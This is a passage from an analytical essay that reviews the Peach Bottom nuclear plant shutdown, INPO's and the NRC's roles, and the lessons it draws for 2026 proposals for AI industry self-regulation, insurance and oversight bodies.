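This broadly agrees with Rees, who credits peer pressure and regulatory force together on pages 110 to 118 of his book. In *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), Neil Gunningham and Rees argued more generally, in Trout's summary, that a regime like INPO's lasts only while the industry faces a standing threat of more regulation. Peach Bottom gives their argument some support, but the threat alone was evidently not enough to move a company as stubborn as PECo. It put up with INPO's criticism for years while the NRC had the power to close the plant, and changed its leadership only after the NRC had done so.

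Trout gives a different account in a footnote that cites the same pages of Rees, writing that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of the two executives by leaking damning information to the NRC. "Leaking" suggests that INPO went behind PECo's back, but the surviving letters show that Pate asked PECo to give his letter to the NRC, and PECo did so eighteen days later under Austin's signature. The NRC's 1988 evaluation describes the same sequence. "Orchestrated" is defensible, since Pate chose the readers and PECo could hardly refuse without looking as though it had something to hide.

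An earlier leak is still possible. In September 1987 INPO's spokeswoman would not tell Inside N.R.C. whether the institute had shared information about Peach Bottom with the NRC. The telephone call of 11 September shows that NRC officials and the panel were talking, but in that call the NRC supplied the information. Rees may have heard in his interviews about contacts that the files don't record. Until evidence of a leak appears, it is safer to say that INPO made PECo itself disclose the criticism.

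### Outside checks and the line organisation

Pate's advice to cut back checks by people outside the line organisation is harder to accept, because the General Electric engineers who exposed the sleeping were outsiders. He objected to a long list of measures, including the full-time shift inspectors (whom PECo had withdrawn in December 1987), a management assistance staff, a larger role for quality assurance, and extra groups to check that the other checks were working. He considered some of them necessary, but thought that employees would take them together as a sign that top management had no faith in its new managers. He also thought they would blur responsibility, since a supervisor could leave poor work for an inspector to find. He suspected that PECo was adding them mainly to please the NRC.

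This makes sense if the managers are competent and honest. But shift superintendents at Peach Bottom had themselves slept on duty, and a chain of command is unlikely to report misconduct in which its own members take part. Pate objected to placing watchers beside the people who were supposed to be in charge, but he accepted some outside scrutiny. He ran an outside body, and in August 1987 he had urged PECo's directors to set up a permanent one to oversee the company's nuclear work.

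The engineers could report the operators but not discipline them, which suggests that a plant needs both independent oversight and a clear line of authority. The plan that the NRC accepted in October 1988 put the site under one vice president with a direct chain of command. It also strengthened oversight by expanding quality assurance, adding executives from outside PECo to the company's nuclear review board, and giving a committee of directors a continuing role.

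### Fines and restart

In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine PECo $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. It also fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC had never before fined individual operators. NRC staff had considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it because the operators had admitted their conduct and completed retraining, their experience was useful, and management bore much of the blame. The shift superintendents had already lost their licences when PECo removed them from licensed duties.

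PECo decided not to contest the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), and its co-owners were liable for part of it. The fine equaled roughly a week of PECo's spending on replacement electricity, which was about $5 million a month while the plant was closed. A member of the state's utility commission suspected that the NRC had announced the fines to clear the way for a quick restart, but Three Mile Island Alert, which reports his letters, gives no evidence of a deal.

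Before allowing a restart, the NRC required PECo to identify the root causes of the shutdown, carry out an approved plan to correct them and pass inspections. INPO's role in the process was now more open. In March 1988 the NRC had asked PECo for anything it gave INPO about the restart and for the results of INPO's upcoming evaluations, so the regulator would see confidential INPO work.

Those evaluations may have delayed the restart. On 12 October PECo sent the NRC its own panel's findings in *Report on the Restart Review Panel's Assessment of Readiness for Restart* (1988). A week later INPO told the company that its operators needed more simulator training and that managers and shift supervisors had to correct significant problems more effectively. Two days later PECo postponed the restart to the second quarter of 1989. The NRC released a favourable evaluation of the restart plan the same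 month, so at this point INPO seems to have been harder to satisfy on the crews' readiness than the NRC was on the plan.

In September 1988 Pennsylvania's government ordered PECo and INPO to release files on their investigations of the plant. PECo appealed, but in February 1989 it agreed to let the state see confidential material and monitor the plant. PECo had meanwhile received another fine, of $50,000, after the NRC found security guards asleep or inattentive. The problem therefore extended beyond the control room and had continued after the change of chief executive.

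A memo filed with Stello's enforcement paper records what Commissioner James Curtiss learned at Peach Bottom in March 1989. About half of the new managers came from outside PECo, and the company had begun to promote people for performance instead of seniority. The inspectors saw no significant obstacle to a restart, though they worried that PECo was giving too much attention to the operators and too little to other programmes. Curtiss was concerned that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months, when the reactors would have only just returned to service.

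The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April to let the plant reopen. Curtiss was abroad, and Kenneth Rogers abstained because he had once sat on PECo's board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 24 of the 39 control room operators had been there at the time of the shutdown. PECo had retrained them all and replaced the high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The newspaper reported that the vote lifted the shutdown order, but Three Mile Island Alert says that only Unit 2 ran from April and that the order ended on 5 October, when Unit 3 could also restart.

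Estimates of the total cost range from about $250 million to $300 million, the figure a PECo spokesman gave in April 1989. A newspaper breakdown that October included $168 million for replacement electricity and $46 million in penalties from the state and its utility commission. PECo did not settle with its co-owners until 1992.

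## INPO since 1989 and the proposals for AI self-regulation

### INPO's record after Peach Bottom

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began its work. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, summed up the change as "63/92" in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. This apparently means that a typical plant went from delivering 63 per cent of its potential output to 92 per cent. The median then stayed between 90.9 and 92.0 per cent from 2007 to 2014.

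It is harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have run without INPO, at a time when the NRC was also pressing them to improve. But the result helps explain why utilities kept supporting INPO after the shock of Three Mile Island had faded. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so following INPO's advice could pay for itself.

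INPO still keeps its evaluations confidential, and Ellis counts this among the reasons they work. The secrecy matters more when the public regulator relies on INPO, as the NRC now does. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety.

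In 2026 the NRC, under direction from the White House, was planning to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by the industry's own safety culture and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO's process missed the sleeping at Peach Bottom. If the NRC does less because INPO is strict, utilities will also have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring INPO.

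INPO can no longer assume that every reactor company will join. Nine companies were taking part in a federal pilot programme for new reactors in April 2026, and Camacho found only one of them in INPO's programme for suppliers. Morris said that newcomers had not seen INPO's benefits and were likely to regard it as red tape. The startup Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. INPO was in contact with a dozen other companies, and in July TerraPower became the first developer of advanced reactors to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Insurers may eventually push others to join, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

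### What AI researchers take from INPO

Researchers were recommending INPO as a model for AI companies well before the 2026 proposals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares it with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, and suggests that INPO may have worked better because the NRC can monitor it and impose real penalties. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise without burdening them too much. But they address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they evidently do not expect industry groups to manage alone.

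Trout, who wrote about an "AI Three Mile Island", makes a more detailed case. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup that could benefit from his recommendation that the law require AI developers to buy insurance. He says that he finished the research before joining the company and that it did not fund the work.

He starts by noting that AI developers share a reputation. A disaster at one could turn the public against all of them and set the technology back for a generation. But a developer that cuts corners keeps the whole gain and bears only part of that loss, so each has reason to take less care than the industry needs. Trout adds a problem that would remain even if every developer were altruistic. When many developers judge separately whether a powerful system is safe to release, a single overconfident developer could release a dangerous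 system, and this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows.

He concludes that developers need some way to police each other. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that in April 2026 included every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Trout thinks the forum has "a very long way to go" to become another INPO. The forum's website lists a safety fund, information-sharing and working groups, but no programme of inspections.

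Trout would therefore make the few largest developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that they owned together. They would vote for its board and so have a formal say in each other's conduct, and the government's approval would protect them from antitrust law when they agreed on safety practices. He wants them to pay premiums in advance, citing the nuclear industry. From 1975 the law made reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would have paid only after the accident, and they created no effective safety body until after Three Mile Island.

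Peach Bottom gives this plan only modest support, since there is little sign that NEIL put pressure on PECo before the shutdown. Relying on shared reputation also has a drawback, because it gives companies a reason to hide faults as well as to fix them. Trout reports that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear utilities pressed for a settlement to keep the rest out of the news.

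### The standards body proposed in 2026

AI executives have mostly looked to a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry-funded private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas explains that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which can fine its members or bar them from the business. A broker could hardly disregard FINRA for years as PECo disregarded INPO.

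Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI oversight body modeled on FINRA on 14 July 2026. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that AI companies would fund the body, which would vet the most powerful models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Independent technical experts would review the models under federal oversight, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model.

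Hassabis's rivals praised the idea but had their own plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. The US Treasury was developing a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

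On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

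Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported on 28 September that they had then decided to go ahead without the government. The new authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided how it would enforce any of this. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, and it does not appear to have started work by the beginning of December. In October the White House and several leading companies also published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

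Press reports on these plans discuss FINRA but not INPO. However, a standards authority without government oversight would have more in common with INPO, because FINRA gets its power over brokers from the SEC. Unless Congress or an agency intervened, the authority would have to rely largely on persuasion.

### Objections and replies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. Axios describes a similar fear of regulatory capture, in which the rules end up protecting the biggest companies. Most startups lack the lawyers and security teams that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have to handle a complicated certification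 process.

Thomas, who advocates a FINRA for AI under a new federal agency, answers these points. He argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance would deter few additional competitors. A startup could object to an unfair rule during public consultation, and the agency could reject the rule. He also points out that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, which is harder to see. These are good replies for his own design, but the September plan has no agency to reject a rule. The plan would also lack the antitrust protection that Congress gave FINRA, which could matter if three competitors agreed to delay their products.

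INPO's low ratings of Peach Bottom show that a body run by its members can judge them harshly. But PECo changed its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant. This supports Bill Gates's view, reported by Stan, that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

Some critics want outside scrutiny but would organise it differently. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns against letting developers choose who verifies their models, because a rogue AI system may harm people who are neither its developers nor its customers. It prefers the model of American car insurers, who pay for independent safety ratings and lose money if the ratings are wrong. The same objection would apply to the new authority's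 certified auditors if each company could choose its own.

### The Peach Bottom chain in AI

AI companies do have inside witnesses. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, echoed him. Their warnings were about the direction of a whole industry, so an inspector would have much less to check than at Peach Bottom, where engineers complained that operators were sleeping on duty and the NRC could confirm it within a week.

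California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it somewhat easier to bring specific complaints. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. But California has no inspectors stationed at AI companies, whereas the NRC had them at Peach Bottom.

One counterpart to INPO's expert evaluations is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has spent three years testing frontier models in partnership with their developers. The institute explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to contribute expertise, not impose requirements. It is a government body, but like INPO it depends on companies choosing to follow its advice. AI companies would find it difficult to copy INPO's use of peer evaluators, because an evaluator on loan from a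 rival would learn trade secrets. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Outside safety bodies have no established way to reach an AI company's board, and the reports on the 2026 plans do not describe one. AI boards may also find it harder than PECo's did to act on a letter like Pate's, because PECo's directors did not have to worry about a staff revolt. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

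Several firms, including Munich Re and Chubb, now insure against AI failures, but Trout found in 2025 that their policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents. The AI industry has no mutual insurer that, like NEIL, has access to an expert body's reports.

Large investors are the nearest equivalent to Peach Bottom's co-owners. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Other utilities similarly owned part of Peach Bottom, though they were not PECo's rivals in the same way. Anthropic was still weighing a share offering in July 2026, according to Claims Journal, and went public in November, so it now has many more shareholders who could sue over a problem it had concealed. But investors also want fast growth and may not welcome a delay. The co-owners' role may also have mattered little at Peach Bottom.

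No AI regulator has the NRC's power to stop operations until a company proves that it is fit to resume. The US government can improvise something similar. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies complained that the measures were excessive. The NRC's order had a firmer basis, because PECo held a licence with known conditions.

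Blocking a release is also weaker than shutting down a reactor, because the company can still develop the model and use it internally. The AI Security Institute warns that risks are now emerging during development. State laws do not fill this gap. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation by developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At Peach Bottom, the lost output cost PECo far more than the NRC's fine did.

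### Whether AI companies share one another's fate

Ellis subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", and he answered the second question by saying that nuclear utilities were unusual. A single accident had transformed their industry. They served different regions and competed little, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

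AI companies have none of these advantages to the same degree. They keep much of their research secret and have not yet had an accident like Three Mile Island. They also compete for the same customers, so a better model from one company takes business from the rest, whereas a utility lost nothing when a reactor in another state ran well. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, AI-related shares fell.

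This rivalry has already weakened some safety commitments. According to Thomas, Anthropic dropped a guarantee about new models because it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing. INPO's advice could save a utility money by preventing shutdowns, but an AI company that spends longer on testing may release its model later than its rivals.

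AI developers do share some interests. After Anthropic's models alarmed officials in the summer of 2026, the government intervened over OpenAI's models as well, and the leaders of rival companies began to support similar rules. A serious accident would probably bring the companies closer together. But Trout notes that the government might rescue the industry after a disaster if it considers AI vital to the economy and national security. The more developers expect a rescue, the less reason they have to fear each other's mistakes.

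Thomas expects an AI version of FINRA to have about a dozen members, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000 brokers. Having so few members would make each one easier to watch but also more powerful. INPO had dozens of plants to compare, and it could offend PECo without losing most of its income. A body that depended on three companies might not survive if one of them left.

The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and argues that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Reactor startups may be a better guide to AI companies than the utilities of 1979. Like AI companies, they are new, have different designs and have not had an accident. Most of those in the federal pilot programme had not joined INPO, even though the history of their industry shows how much one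 company's accident can harm the others.
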